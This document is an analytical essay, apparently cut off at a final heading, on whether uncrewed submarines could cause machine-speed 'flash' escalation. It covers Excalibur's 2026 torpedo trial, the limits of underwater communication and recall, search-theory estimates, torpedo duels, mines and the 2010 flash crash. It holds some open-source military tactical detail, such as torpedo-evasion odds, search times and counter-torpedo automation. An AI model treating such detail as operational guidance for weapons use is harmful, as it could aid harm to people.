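# The slow pace of undersea warfare and the risk of machine-speed escalation

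## The argument and the background it needs

Undersea warfare involves finding, tracking, attacking and hiding submarines and, increasingly, threatening or guarding the cables, pipelines and sensors on the seabed. Crewed submarines have dominated it for more than a century. Navies now also use uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), which range from gliders that two people can lift to submarines more than ten metres long. A few UUVs can carry weapons, and software does a growing share of the work that once needed a crew.

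This has extended an older worry about automated weapons to undersea warfare. Some analysts fear that opposing machines could escalate a clash faster than people could stop it. Sceptics reply that this is unlikely underwater, because incidents there take hours or days to unfold and governments learn of them late and in fragments, so people have time to take charge. Their critics answer that late and fragmentary news creates dangers of its own.

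### Escalation, deliberate and otherwise

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including the step from peace to war. Using heavier weapons raises the intensity, and fighting in new places, attacking new kinds of target or drawing in new participants widens the scope. Strategists usually classify escalation by the intention behind the act that caused it.

Germany escalated deliberately when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917. Its leaders expected the campaign to bring the United States into the war and gambled that Britain would give in first. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other to see it as crossing a line. In the autumn of 1950 American commanders in Korea chose to advance towards the Chinese border, misjudged how Beijing would interpret this, and found themselves at war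 with China.

Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a strike on the wrong building. The other side may not believe it was an accident. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States blamed a targeting error and China rejected the explanation. This was a problem of attribution, which means deciding who caused an event and whether they did it on purpose.

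Uncrewed vehicles can contribute to all of these. If a vehicle's software mistakes a trawler for a warship and the vehicle sinks it, any escalation that follows is accidental. If the vehicle carries out its orders perfectly in waters that a rival regards as closed, the escalation is inadvertent, because someone sent it there on purpose but misjudged the reaction.

### Flash escalation

Flash escalation, or flash war, is escalation driven by opposing automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. The term describes a mechanism and a speed, so it can apply whether or not the escalation was intended. A malfunction could start a flash war, and so could a shot that somebody ordered.

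The argument's best-known proponent is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre started with the air-defence systems that navies already have. Since at least the 1980s these have had an automatic mode, because a salvo of incoming missiles leaves people too little time to deal with each one. Once the crew switches the mode on, the machine detects and shoots. Scharre expects this limited use of machine control to expand until, perhaps several decades from now, swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. Commanders could then adjust the drones' general instructions but could not intervene in the fighting itself. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which this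 happens a "battlefield singularity".

Scharre's model for what might go wrong comes from finance, where trading algorithms respond to one another in milliseconds and have produced sudden collapses such as the flash crash of 2010. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices swing too far, but war has no equivalent. Scharre also argues that armed forces might build similarly fast systems despite their misgivings, because each side expects the other to speed up. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

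This forecast is based on an analogy, and no publicly known clash has yet followed the pattern. Scharre mentions accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly aircraft, but these involved one side's machines and its own pilots.

The pattern also requires tight coupling, meaning that one system's act sets off another's without a human decision in between. This is different from autonomy, which is a vehicle's ability to choose its actions, within its orders, without contact with an operator. For example, a moored mine needs no operator once it is in the water, yet two hostile minefields can lie in the same strait for years without either setting off the other. Much of the sceptical argument is that uncrewed submarines, however sophisticated, will be more like the minefields than the trading algorithms in this respect.

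The swarms Scharre describes in the interview operate in the air, on land, on the sea's surface and under water, and they are "networked". Under water, most of the difficulty lies in networking them.

### Uncrewed submarines in late 2026

Gliders, among the smallest of these vehicles, are about two metres long. They sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn that motion into forward progress at roughly half a knot, slower than walking pace. They can stay out for months, mostly measuring temperature and salinity, which govern how sound travels. Torpedo-shaped survey vehicles make three to five knots for a day or so at a time, and navies use them to hunt mines and inspect the seabed. The largest vehicles, which navies call extra-large UUVs, matter most for escalation because they can carry heavy sensors, mines or torpedoes and travel far enough to use them in another country's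 waters.

Even the large ones are slow, because moving quickly underwater uses so much energy. The power needed to push a hull through water grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power, and a given battery runs out in about a quarter of the distance. Echo Voyager, Boeing's prototype for the American programme, had a top speed of about eight knots and an economical speed of about three.

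Britain's vessel is XV Excalibur, which the Plymouth firm MSubs built under a three-year programme called Project Cetus. It is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes, and the British government notice *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* describes it as the largest uncrewed underwater vessel the Royal Navy has trialled. According to Janes, the Ministry of Defence handed it over in December 2025. It is a demonstrator, and the Royal Navy (2025) ruled out operational duties for it at its naming ceremony. Army Recognition's trade-press report *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* credits it with more than 30 days submerged. A vehicle travelling at three knots would cover about 2,160 nautical miles (4,000 km) in 30 days, a little more than the distance from Plymouth to Newfoundland.

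The American Orca, which Boeing developed from Echo Voyager, is much bigger, at about 26 metres with its payload section. The US Navy received the first test vehicle in December 2023 and wanted the Orca mainly for laying mines. Its designers aimed for a range of 6,500 nautical miles, or about three months at three knots. A diesel generator recharges the batteries near the surface.

Australia has gone furthest towards buying a fleet. After trials of Ghost Shark, which the American company Anduril developed with the Australian navy, Australia decided to invest up to A$1.7 billion in the vehicles (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*). China publishes little, but it paraded two types of very large vehicle through Beijing in September 2025. Outside analysts estimate from photographs that one of them, marked AJX002, is 18 to 20 metres long. Russia's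 nuclear-armed vehicle, Poseidon, belongs in a separate discussion about deterrence.

In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, Furgolle (2026) judged truly autonomous underwater drones to be an embryonic technology as of January 2026. The Furgolle standard was demanding. A truly autonomous drone would deploy far from its base, work for long periods without outside intervention, adapt to what its sensors picked up, and react to events using only the data it held. People still operated or supervised most underwater drones remotely, and communications and endurance were improving more slowly than other aspects of the technology. Most navies were buying commercial products and testing them cautiously. Furgolle also expects cost, maintenance and a shortage of skilled staff to limit how many drones navies field.

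Furgolle concedes that a self-propelled, guided torpedo fits the definition of a drone, but leaves torpedoes out of the study. The omission is reasonable for a study of reusable vehicles, but it matters for escalation because torpedoes, which navies have owned for decades, react faster than any other undersea machine.

Better software will presumably change some of these judgements, perhaps soon. The sceptical argument does not depend on them, because it is meant to apply even to fully autonomous vehicles.

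### The torpedo firing of September 2026

On 13 September 2026 Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo, a weapon for sinking ships and submarines, on a British test range off north-west Scotland. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British announcement, called it the first torpedo launch by either Britain or the United States from an uncrewed undersea vessel. Rafidiarimanda notes that Ukraine had already attacked the Russian fleet with an explosive underwater drone, the Sub Sea Baby.

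The British government described the event as a live firing. Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, relays a more modest American account, in which the event was a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo. Engineers mainly wanted to know whether the mechanical, electrical and software connections between weapon and vehicle worked. The test was part of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rafidiarimanda says the US Navy's rapid-capabilities office approved the project in February 2026, only about seven months before the launch.

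It is much less clear what part people played in the decision to fire. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that Excalibur carried a specialist management system "to fire and control" the torpedo. That places the firing mechanism aboard the vehicle but doesn't show who or what decided to fire. An onboard system can release a weapon when a remote operator commands it, at a time and place that someone set beforehand, or on its own assessment of a target. Neither the Prime Minister's Office nor the fuller report in Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) specifies which of these happened.

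A person probably cleared the shot, since the trial used an exercise weapon on an instrumented range with no enemy, but no published account confirms this. Nor do the accounts describe Excalibur searching for a target or choosing one. The trial showed that a 19-tonne uncrewed submarine can carry and launch a full-sized torpedo. A follow-on project, CUTLASS, will take up harder questions. Naval Today reports that it will use Anduril's Dive-XL vehicle to work on "command and control architectures" and on how commanders would employ such weapons.

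### Why the vehicles must act alone

An aerial drone can usually send pictures to its operator and receive orders within a second or so, but a submerged vehicle usually cannot, because salt water conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves.

Physicists express the effect as a skin depth, the distance over which a wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent. In typical seawater, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. FM radio, at 100 megahertz, has a skin depth of 2.5 centimetres. Navies broadcast to their submarines at very low frequencies, around 20 kilohertz, where the skin depth is nearly 1.8 metres. Ten metres down, such a signal has about one part in 80,000 of the power it had just below the surface, which a good receiver can still use. Thirty metres down, it has one part in several hundred trillion.

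Very low frequencies also carry very little information, and transmitting them takes an enormous antenna ashore, so the vehicle can receive messages but cannot reply. Satellite navigation signals use far higher frequencies, which fade out almost at the surface, so a submerged vehicle must also work out its own position.

Sound travels well under water, and engineers have long used it to control vehicles. Furgolle describes a research vehicle that the University of Washington developed with US Navy money from the 1950s. Operators directed it by sound at depths of up to 3,000 metres. But sound moves at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio, so a message to a vehicle ten kilometres away and its reply take 13 seconds in total. An acoustic modem might manage a few kilobits per second over a few kilometres, less than an old dial-up telephone line, and the rate drops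 with distance because water absorbs the higher frequencies that carry the most data. Echoes from the surface and the seabed also garble the signal. Transmitting also reveals the vehicle's presence to any listener nearby, so a vehicle on a covert task can seldom risk it.

In July 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away (Royal Navy, 2025). Cables and satellites can carry a signal around the world in a fraction of a second, but getting it through the last stretch of water is difficult. A vehicle can deal with this by trailing an antenna, staying near an acoustic relay or surfacing, but each method ties it to a place or makes it easier to find. These methods therefore suit a trial or a patrol along a friendly cable better than a mission off a hostile coast.

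So for much of a long mission the vehicle follows the orders it had on departure, perhaps with updates at fixed times. The same gap limits recall, which means getting an order to stop or return to the vehicle and having it obey. If a vehicle listens for messages every twelve hours, an order to turn back waits six hours on average and twelve at most.

Commanders, then, are pushed to hand decisions to machines mainly by the speed of combat in the air and by limited communication under water. An uncrewed submarine may need more autonomy than any aerial drone, yet interact far less with other machines, friendly or hostile. High autonomy can therefore coexist with loose coupling, and the sceptics base their argument on that combination.

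### The sceptical argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Flash escalation needs opposing machines that detect and answer each other's acts faster than people can step in.
2. Under water, finding and reaching an opponent takes hours or days.
3. Incidents become known late and unclearly, so automated systems elsewhere have little to react to.
4. The delay leaves the response to people, who use it to check and hold back.

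Premise 1 lists the conditions for a flash war, and premises 2 and 3 are claims that those conditions are absent at sea. Premise 2 concerns the vehicles, which spend most of their time searching and have few chances to exchange fire. It is a claim about typical cases, since a torpedo fired at close range arrives within minutes. Premise 3 concerns the missile batteries, aircraft and fleets outside the immediate area, which might join in if they learned from their sensors what had happened. Usually they would have only a contact, a sensor reading that may or may not be a vessel or weapon. Somebody must then try to classify the contact, that is, decide what it is, before attribution can begin.

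In premise 1, "faster than people can step in" compares the speed of the fighting with the speed of human intervention, and the sea slows both. If two vehicles need six hours to find and attack each other, that is slow by the standards of air defence, but still too fast for a commander whose next chance to reach either of them is in twelve hours. The sceptic can reply that a single exchange between two isolated vehicles is not yet a flash war, which needs one exchange to set off another. That seems right, but the sceptic's argument then relies more on the isolation of the fight (premise 3) and less on its slowness (premise 2).

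The first three premises, if true, are enough to make flash escalation under water unlikely, but they leave open whether a slower crisis would end well. Only premise 4 supports the further conclusion that such a crisis would probably stay under control. It is a claim about governments and naval staffs, and physics provides little evidence for or against it.

Premise 1 is close to Scharre's account of flash war, although Scharre offers that account as a warning and does not exempt the sea. Furgolle's study supports some of what premises 2 and 3 assume, namely that water is opaque and that communication through it is poor, but Furgolle presents these as limits on what drones can do and does not claim that they slow escalation. Neither author puts the four premises together. The argument is a reconstruction, and its conclusion should not be attributed to either of them.

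Scharre's defence of human judgement gives premise 4 some support. Scharre argues that people can follow vague guidance, such as permission to defend themselves without starting a war, and that it is uncertain whether machines would grasp the consequences in the same way. Scharre's main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov had only minutes to respond. He doubted the system, thought five missiles made no sense as an opening attack, and called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction.

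The counterargument is against premise 4, and Petrov's case helps show why. Radar stations gave him a second, independent view of the same patch of sky. A naval staff that learns on Tuesday that a submarine missed its scheduled signal on Sunday may have no comparable source to check. It has hundreds of times as long as Petrov had, but may still end up with less information. It still has to decide something, and may fill the gap with what it already believes about the other side. It can also put forces on alert or retaliate on the surface or in the air, where events move quickly. A rival that sees those preparations but doesn't know about the missing submarine then has to guess the reason for them.

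Delay may also lead governments to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A state has less reason to hold a vehicle back if it expects the vehicle to go unnoticed for days and expects to be able to deny owning it. Vehicles already at sea also keep following their old orders while officials deliberate, and a government that has decided on restraint may be unable to send them new ones until they next come up to receive messages.

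## How slow undersea warfare is, and where it is fast

According to premise 2, finding and reaching an opponent under water takes hours or days, but this combines several stages that range from seconds to weeks. An attacker travels to an area, searches it, detects something, classifies it and sends a weapon, and someone eventually reports the result to headquarters.

The sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano on 2 May 1982, during the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, shows both the slow and the fast sides of undersea warfare. The British nuclear-powered submarine HMS Conqueror had been shadowing the cruiser's group since 30 April, according to the Royal Naval Association's *2 May*. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano* gives the prime minister's account of what followed. The naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, sent permission to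 attack at 1.30 pm. Conqueror did not report receiving it until after 5 pm, and torpedoed the cruiser just before 8 pm. Officials in London knew that the torpedoes had hit, but did not learn for some hours that the ship had sunk.

The shadowing lasted two days and the order took most of an afternoon, but the torpedoes ran for a few minutes at most. The Argentine response was also quick. Destroyers dropped depth charges for more than two hours, according to the British commander's official dispatch in The Gazette, but missed.

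### Transit and search

An uncrewed vehicle would usually take longer than Conqueror to get into position. At four knots, it would need more than five days to reach a patrol area 500 nautical miles (930 km) away, while a nuclear submarine making 20 knots would need 25 hours. But a government can move the vehicle into position weeks before a crisis, and the slow transit then adds nothing to the time available once the crisis begins.

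The vehicle then has to find something. The standard estimate of how long that takes comes from Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who developed a theory of search for the US Navy during the Second World War. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains his random-search formula for people who plan rescues:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

P is the probability that the searcher has detected the target after searching for a time t. A is the area that contains the target, v is the searcher's speed, and W is the sweep width, the width of the strip that the sensor effectively covers as it moves. A sensor that detects everything within two miles on either side, and nothing farther away, has a sweep width of four miles. The term exp(−Wvt/A) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −Wvt/A.

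The formula can be derived by dividing the searcher's track into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of Wvt/n, so its chance of crossing a motionless target that could be anywhere in the search area A is Wvt/(nA). If the pieces are placed randomly relative to one another, the chance that they all miss is (1 − Wvt/(nA))ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−Wvt/A), so the chance of finding the target approaches 1 − exp(−Wvt/A).

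Suppose a vehicle searches at random, at 4 knots and with a sweep width of 4 nautical miles, for a target somewhere in 10,000 square nautical miles, an area slightly smaller than Taiwan. It sweeps 16 square nautical miles an hour, so the mean search time is 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 hours, or 26 days. Its chance of success is about 4 per cent after a day and 24 per cent after a week. Reaching 95 per cent takes 78 days, three times the mean. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives the same relationship as a rule of thumb, that a random search takes about three times as long to reach 95 per cent as an exhaustive search for a stationary target takes to cover the whole area.

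The 26-day figure depends on several assumptions. A vehicle that swept the area in parallel lanes would finish in 625 hours and find a motionless target after about 312 on average, so a systematic search can at best halve the time. It saves less time against a moving target, which may wander into lanes the vehicle has already covered. Stefanick therefore treats the search for a submarine as random even when the searcher follows a plan.

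On the other hand, a moving target can come within the searcher's range by itself, so the search time depends on their relative speed. For a submarine wandering at 10 knots and a searcher moving at 4, the relative speed averages about 10.4 knots, which cuts the mean search from 26 days to 10. This assumes the submarine isn't trying to avoid the searcher.

Sweep width is the most questionable assumption, because navies keep the real figures secret and search time is inversely proportional to it. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a primer from a Washington think tank, suggests that advanced systems might detect submarines at tens to thousands of kilometres, depending on ocean conditions. A sweep width of 40 nautical miles would cut the mean search time in the example to two and a half days.

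Stefanick's evidence supports the smaller figures, at least for passive sonar, which only listens. Submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, can find a quiet submarine. But the submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has a chance to leave.

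The size of the search area matters just as much. In 100 square miles of water, perhaps the approach to a strait, the same slow vehicle would need only about six hours on average. Stefanick points out that an attacker can skip the search by waiting outside a port and following a submarine out. Twenty-six days is a reasonable illustration for open water where the searcher has no good intelligence, but a poor one for the crowded straits and harbour approaches where rival navies often meet.

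Under the formula, the time already spent searching also does not affect how much longer the search is likely to take. A vehicle that has found nothing for three weeks must still wait 26 days on average. But a vehicle has about a 1 per cent chance of finding its target in the first six hours of its search. If a hundred vehicles each searched a separate area of this size, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of at least one contact in that time. Encounters are rare for any one vehicle, but commanders cannot use the average wait to predict when the next will happen.

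### Detection, classification and losing contact

Detecting a target within range is much quicker than getting within range. According to Stefanick, searching a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of statistical decisions an hour about whether a target is present. The searcher must listen longer to detect a faint signal, and each false alarm they stop to investigate adds to the delay.

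Classifying an object usually requires observing it more than once. The Coast Guard document gives an example from the patrol that tracks icebergs in the North Atlantic. The patrol's airborne radar detects ships as well as ice, so the operators make overlapping sweeps, work out each object's course and speed, and discard those that move like ships.

Passive sonar generally gives the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. To work out the distance, the listener has to move sideways and measure how the direction changes. A vehicle at four knots takes 15 minutes to move one nautical mile, which shifts the bearing of a stationary source ten miles away by only about six degrees. If the source is moving too, one such manoeuvre may not be enough. A loud vessel close by might not require any manoeuvre, so locating a source can take anything from moments to hours.

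The searcher can also lose the target. Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, calculated how the area to be searched then grows. If a target can move in any direction at speed u and the search begins after a time T, the target may be anywhere in a circle of area π(uT)². A submarine moving at 10 knots and lost for 3 hours could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After 6 hours, the area is about 11,300 square nautical miles, larger than the whole search area in the earlier example.

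The circle also keeps growing during the search. In the simplest version of Morse's model, the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, and a searcher can cover at most vW/(4πu²T) of it. The four-knot vehicle, starting three hours late, could cover less than half of one per cent. An aircraft with the same sweep width and a speed of 150 knots could cover about 16 per cent. Searching for longer than the original delay adds little in either case, because the circle grows faster than the searcher can sweep it.

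These figures support premise 2, since a submarine that fires and slips away has probably escaped anything that arrives hours later. But they also give a commander with a target in contact a reason to shoot at once. Admiral Lewin, Britain's chief of the defence staff in 1982, made this point in an article held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1984). Communication with Conqueror was "far from immediate", nobody could guarantee that it would stay in contact with the Belgrano, and "there may not be a second chance". When searches are slow, each contact is valuable, and people may be willing to spend less time deciding what to do about it.

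### Torpedoes and the return shot

A 50-knot torpedo covers 10 km in about six and a half minutes, while a vehicle moving at four knots takes 81 minutes. The difference matters for uncrewed vehicles that carry their own explosive, which Furgolle says are blurring the line between drones and torpedoes. If one attacks at cruising speed, the target has more than an hour to notice it over that distance. The target has only a few minutes if an uncrewed vehicle launches a torpedo instead, as Excalibur did in September 2026.

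A submarine crew that hears an incoming torpedo knows roughly which direction it came from, and the attacker probably lies in that direction. The crew can fire a torpedo back along the bearing before they know how far away the attacker is or who it is. Even if this return shot misses, it may force the attacker to turn away and stop guiding the first torpedo. Both vessels could be sunk within ten minutes of the first launch.

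P. Kevin Peppe opens an undated article for the Naval Submarine League, an American association, with an imaginary battle. A crew fires on a probable submarine, hears a torpedo coming toward them, and then loses track of the submarine, leaving only the approaching torpedo on their sonar. Peppe writes that the captain must decide "within seconds" where to steer, how to use the return shot and whether to attack again.

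Peppe then models the escape as a game. In the example, the attacker fires a 50-knot torpedo from 5,000 yards (4.6 km) at a submarine with a top speed of 30 knots. If the submarine runs directly away, the torpedo closes at 20 knots and catches it in about seven and a half minutes. If the submarine cuts across the torpedo's path, the chase lasts less than four minutes. But crossing may hide the submarine from a torpedo set to ignore echoes with no Doppler shift, the change in pitch caused by a target moving closer or farther away. That setting helps the torpedo ignore echoes from the seabed and the waves.

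Neither side has a single best choice, because an opponent who knew it could exploit it. In Peppe's solution, the submarine should run away 46 per cent of the time and cross 54 per cent of the time, which holds the attacker's chance of a hit to 46 per cent. These numbers rest on invented probabilities, as Peppe more or less admits. Peppe imagines captains drawing a numbered card to decide, but concludes that people make better tactical decisions than machines because they can judge a particular opponent.

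That may be right about a long duel between experienced captains, but it is less persuasive about the first few seconds after sonar detects a torpedo. Software can easily follow a rule with fixed odds, and an uncrewed submarine with orders to return fire could do so without consulting anyone. Neither distance nor the speed of sound would prevent the rule from working.

### Automatic defence against torpedoes

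Ships' reactions to torpedoes are already becoming partly automatic. A 50-knot torpedo detected 3 km from a ship arrives in just under two minutes. The crew can turn the ship, tow decoys that imitate its noise, or try to destroy the torpedo with a smaller one. Navies call the use of decoys a "soft kill" and interception a "hard kill".

Torpedo defence systems vary in how much they automate. The system that Australia has chosen for its Hunter-class frigates has a sonar and two kinds of decoy, and advises the crew whether to zigzag or turn hard, according to ASDNews' *Boost for Australia's Anti-Submarine Warfare Capability As BAE Australia Selects Ultra Maritime* (2025). The manufacturer's general sales material goes further. Ultra Maritime's *Torpedo Defense Systems* advertises "automated deployment" of both decoys and interceptors, a phrase that does not make clear whether a sailor must approve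 each launch. Because the crew has two minutes or less to act, a navy has an obvious reason to let them authorise the system in advance, as crews already do with the air-defence weapons that Scharre describes.

Naval News' *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Anti-Torpedo Weapon Rollout in Coming Years* reports that the US Navy plans to fit anti-torpedo interceptors to more than 165 surface ships, with development running to 2030. The interceptor, the Mk 58, is a torpedo a little over two metres long that weighs less than 100 kg. A sonar towed behind the ship will supply its targeting information. In Naval News' *Ultra Maritime unveils Layered Torpedo Defense Solution for U.S. Navy* (2026), the manufacturer's chief technology officer describes a system that combines detection, decoys and interceptors so that fleeing is no longer the ship's main response.

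Germany has tested a comparable sequence at sea. Shephard Media's *SeaSpider ATT completes trials in Baltic Sea* describes how sonar detected and located real torpedoes and an underwater vehicle standing in for the threat, and the crew used the data to cue an interceptor. The manufacturer, Atlas Elektronik, calls the interceptor self-guided in *Anti-Torpedo Torpedo SeaSpider* and offers it for submarines as well as ships.

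An interceptor attacks the incoming weapon, not its launcher, so a false alarm may waste only an interceptor. That makes it much less dangerous than an automatic return shot. But similar hardware could be used for automatic defence or automatic counterattack, depending on its software and on what the navy allowed it to do. American attack submarines already carry the Mk 58, and Naval News reports that one version of its software is for attacking submarines while another, still in development, is for stopping torpedoes.

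### Mines

A mine stays in place, and the target comes to it. The oldest types explode when a hull touches them. Influence mines lie on the seabed or float on a cable and sense a ship's magnetic field, its noise, or the slight drop in water pressure as it passes overhead. A processor compares these signals with its settings and detonates the charge if they match. The people who lay the mine can delay its activation, keep it from detonating under the first few ships so that minesweepers pass unharmed, or set a date for it to switch off.

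Some mines hold a torpedo instead of a simple charge. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War design, was moored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine by its sound. The torpedo extended the mine's reach from tens of metres to several kilometres.

A mine may lie in place for months and then detonate within seconds. A ship moving at 15 knots covers 50 metres in six and a half seconds, which is too little time for anyone ashore to intervene even with a perfect connection, and most mines have no connection. Someone decided when to lay the mine and what should set it off, and the political situation may have changed by the time a ship triggers it. An Iranian mine badly damaged an American frigate in 1988.

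Mines don't fully support either side of the argument. In well over a century they have not caused anything like a flash war, which fits the sceptics' comparison of uncrewed submarines to minefields. But the months a mine spends waiting don't help people take control, because nobody is watching it and there is nothing yet to decide.

### Where premise 2 is right

The remaining stage, the report to headquarters, can also be faster than the Belgrano case suggests. On 4 March 2026 the American submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena off Sri Lanka. The frigate sent a distress call before it sank, within about three minutes of the attack. Burgess (2026), in *Hegseth*, reported the American announcement of the sinking the same day, and the Pentagon released a video (ABC News, *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean*, 2026). A surface ship can radio for help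 if its equipment still works, and here the attacker also wanted publicity. A submerged vehicle that disappears sends no distress call, and its owner may notice only when it misses a scheduled message.

| Stage | Time in these examples | Does "hours or days" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | 5 days for 500 nautical miles at 4 knots | Yes, but it may be over before the crisis |
| Search | 26 days on average in open water, 6 hours in a small area | Yes, and often too short |
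| Detection and classification | Moments to hours | Sometimes |
| Torpedo run | 3 to 8 minutes | No |
| Return shot or interception | Seconds to decide, minutes to finish | No |
| Mine | Months of waiting, then seconds | Only for the waiting |
| Report to headquarters | Minutes from a surface ship, hours or longer from a submerged vehicle | Usually |

Premise 2 is right that two undersea opponents take a long time to meet, but wrong about what happens once they are within torpedo range. That stage most resembles flash escalation, because each machine's action can trigger the other's. The long search makes such exchanges infrequent and far apart, but it doesn't slow them down. The reason one exchange would not set off others therefore has to come from premise 3.

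### Would many cheap vehicles shorten the search?

Several programmes aim to spread sensors widely through the sea. The CSIS primer describes American work on sonar-carrying vehicles and on "drop and forget" listening devices that rest on the seabed, both meant to be affordable in large numbers. It also suggests that a swarm could keep monitoring after losing individual vehicles.

For n identical vehicles searching independently, the formula becomes P = 1 − exp(−nWvt/A). Ten of the four-knot vehicles in the same 10,000 square miles would sweep 160 square miles an hour. The mean time until one found the target would fall from 26 days to about two and a half. The chance of success would rise from 4 to 32 per cent after a day, and from 24 to 93 per cent after a week.

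That is a large improvement, but it is still within "hours or days". The navy would need 625 vehicles, one for every 16 square miles, to bring the mean down to one hour. Cheap vehicles would probably also have weaker sensors, and if the sweep width fell by half, the navy would need twice as many.

The swarm would also need time to gather around a target after finding it. Ten vehicles spread evenly over the area would be about 32 nautical miles apart, so the nearest neighbour might need eight hours to arrive, even if it received the message. The vehicle that made the contact could attack alone if it carried a torpedo, but if it carried only sensors, it would have to call something faster.

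The same formula applies to fixed sensors, with the target's speed in place of the searcher's. Ten seabed sensors with the same sweep width would detect a submarine moving at 10 knots after 25 hours on average. If it slowed to 4 knots, the average would rise to more than 60 hours. The submarine would also be quieter, which would probably reduce the sweep width and delay detection further.

The sensors can also find the searching vehicle. Stefanick notes that when two sides search for each other, each side's chance of succeeding first depends on its share of the combined detection rate. Suppose the lone four-knot vehicle is searching for one target in water where the other side has ten fixed sensors, each able to detect it across the same four miles. The sensors' combined rate is ten times the vehicle's, so they have about a 91 per cent chance of making the first detection. A small, quiet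 vehicle would have better odds, but it would still have to pass ten sensors.

Uncrewed vehicles are now targets in undersea warfare as well as participants. In a US Navy exercise in 2026, Ultra Maritime used a passive sensor to detect uncrewed vehicles and an active sonar buoy to locate them, according to Naval Today's *Ultra Maritime tests autonomous technology for counter-UUV and ASW* (2026). The company envisages a network that would give commanders a continuous picture of what is under the water. The account shows that the combination can work, but it gives no detection ranges or times from which to judge how much ocean it could cover.

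A sensor network connected to shore could shorten the attack more than a swarm could. An aircraft at 300 knots reaches a contact 100 nautical miles away in 20 minutes, during which a submarine at 10 knots moves less than four miles. Detection, approach and attack could then all happen within an hour. Stefanick expects such sensors to spread first in waters near their owners' coasts, where they are easiest to install, maintain and protect with aircraft. Premise 2 is most likely to become outdated in those waters.

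## Whether a fast fight between machines would spread

Two uncrewed submarines within torpedo range could fight until one is destroyed, in minutes and without anyone ashore knowing. For that to become a flash war, other machines would have to detect the fight and join it. Premise 1 is the statement of what this requires, and premise 3 is the claim that the sea prevents it. The best-documented case of machines triggering one another comes from finance.

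### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 that afternoon an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, electronically traded contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of whatever volume the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this official account, which staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September.

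High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first but then began selling too. Their trades added to the volume, and the fund's program was set to sell faster as volume rose. By 2.45 and 28 seconds it had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1 per cent. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. Meanwhile, traders who bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares had spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

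At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 per cent.

The spiral depended on traders being able to observe one another, which they could do because the exchange showed everyone the same prices and volumes almost instantly. It also depended on programs responding without consulting a person, and on nothing interrupting them. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that short pauses with an orderly reopening make traders coordinate their offers to buy instead of racing to trade ahead of one another. The pause can't have helped by giving people time to think, because five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what is going wrong in a market.

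The pause did not stop all the selling that the fall had set off. Many investors had left standing orders to sell if a share dropped below a certain price, and these kept triggering after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3.08.

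This supports premise 1, but it also shows that a spiral between machines can be slower than the premise implies. The fall lasted 13 minutes, longer than most torpedo runs, so a spiral can take minutes if it still moves faster than people can understand it. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. It began with an ordinary sale that somebody had ordered.

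The ocean is only partly like the five-second pause. The exchange stopped all traders at the same instant and then let them all see the same prices again. Under water, news reaches each vehicle late or not at all, and the vehicles keep following their orders in the meantime.

### Weapon speed and decision speed

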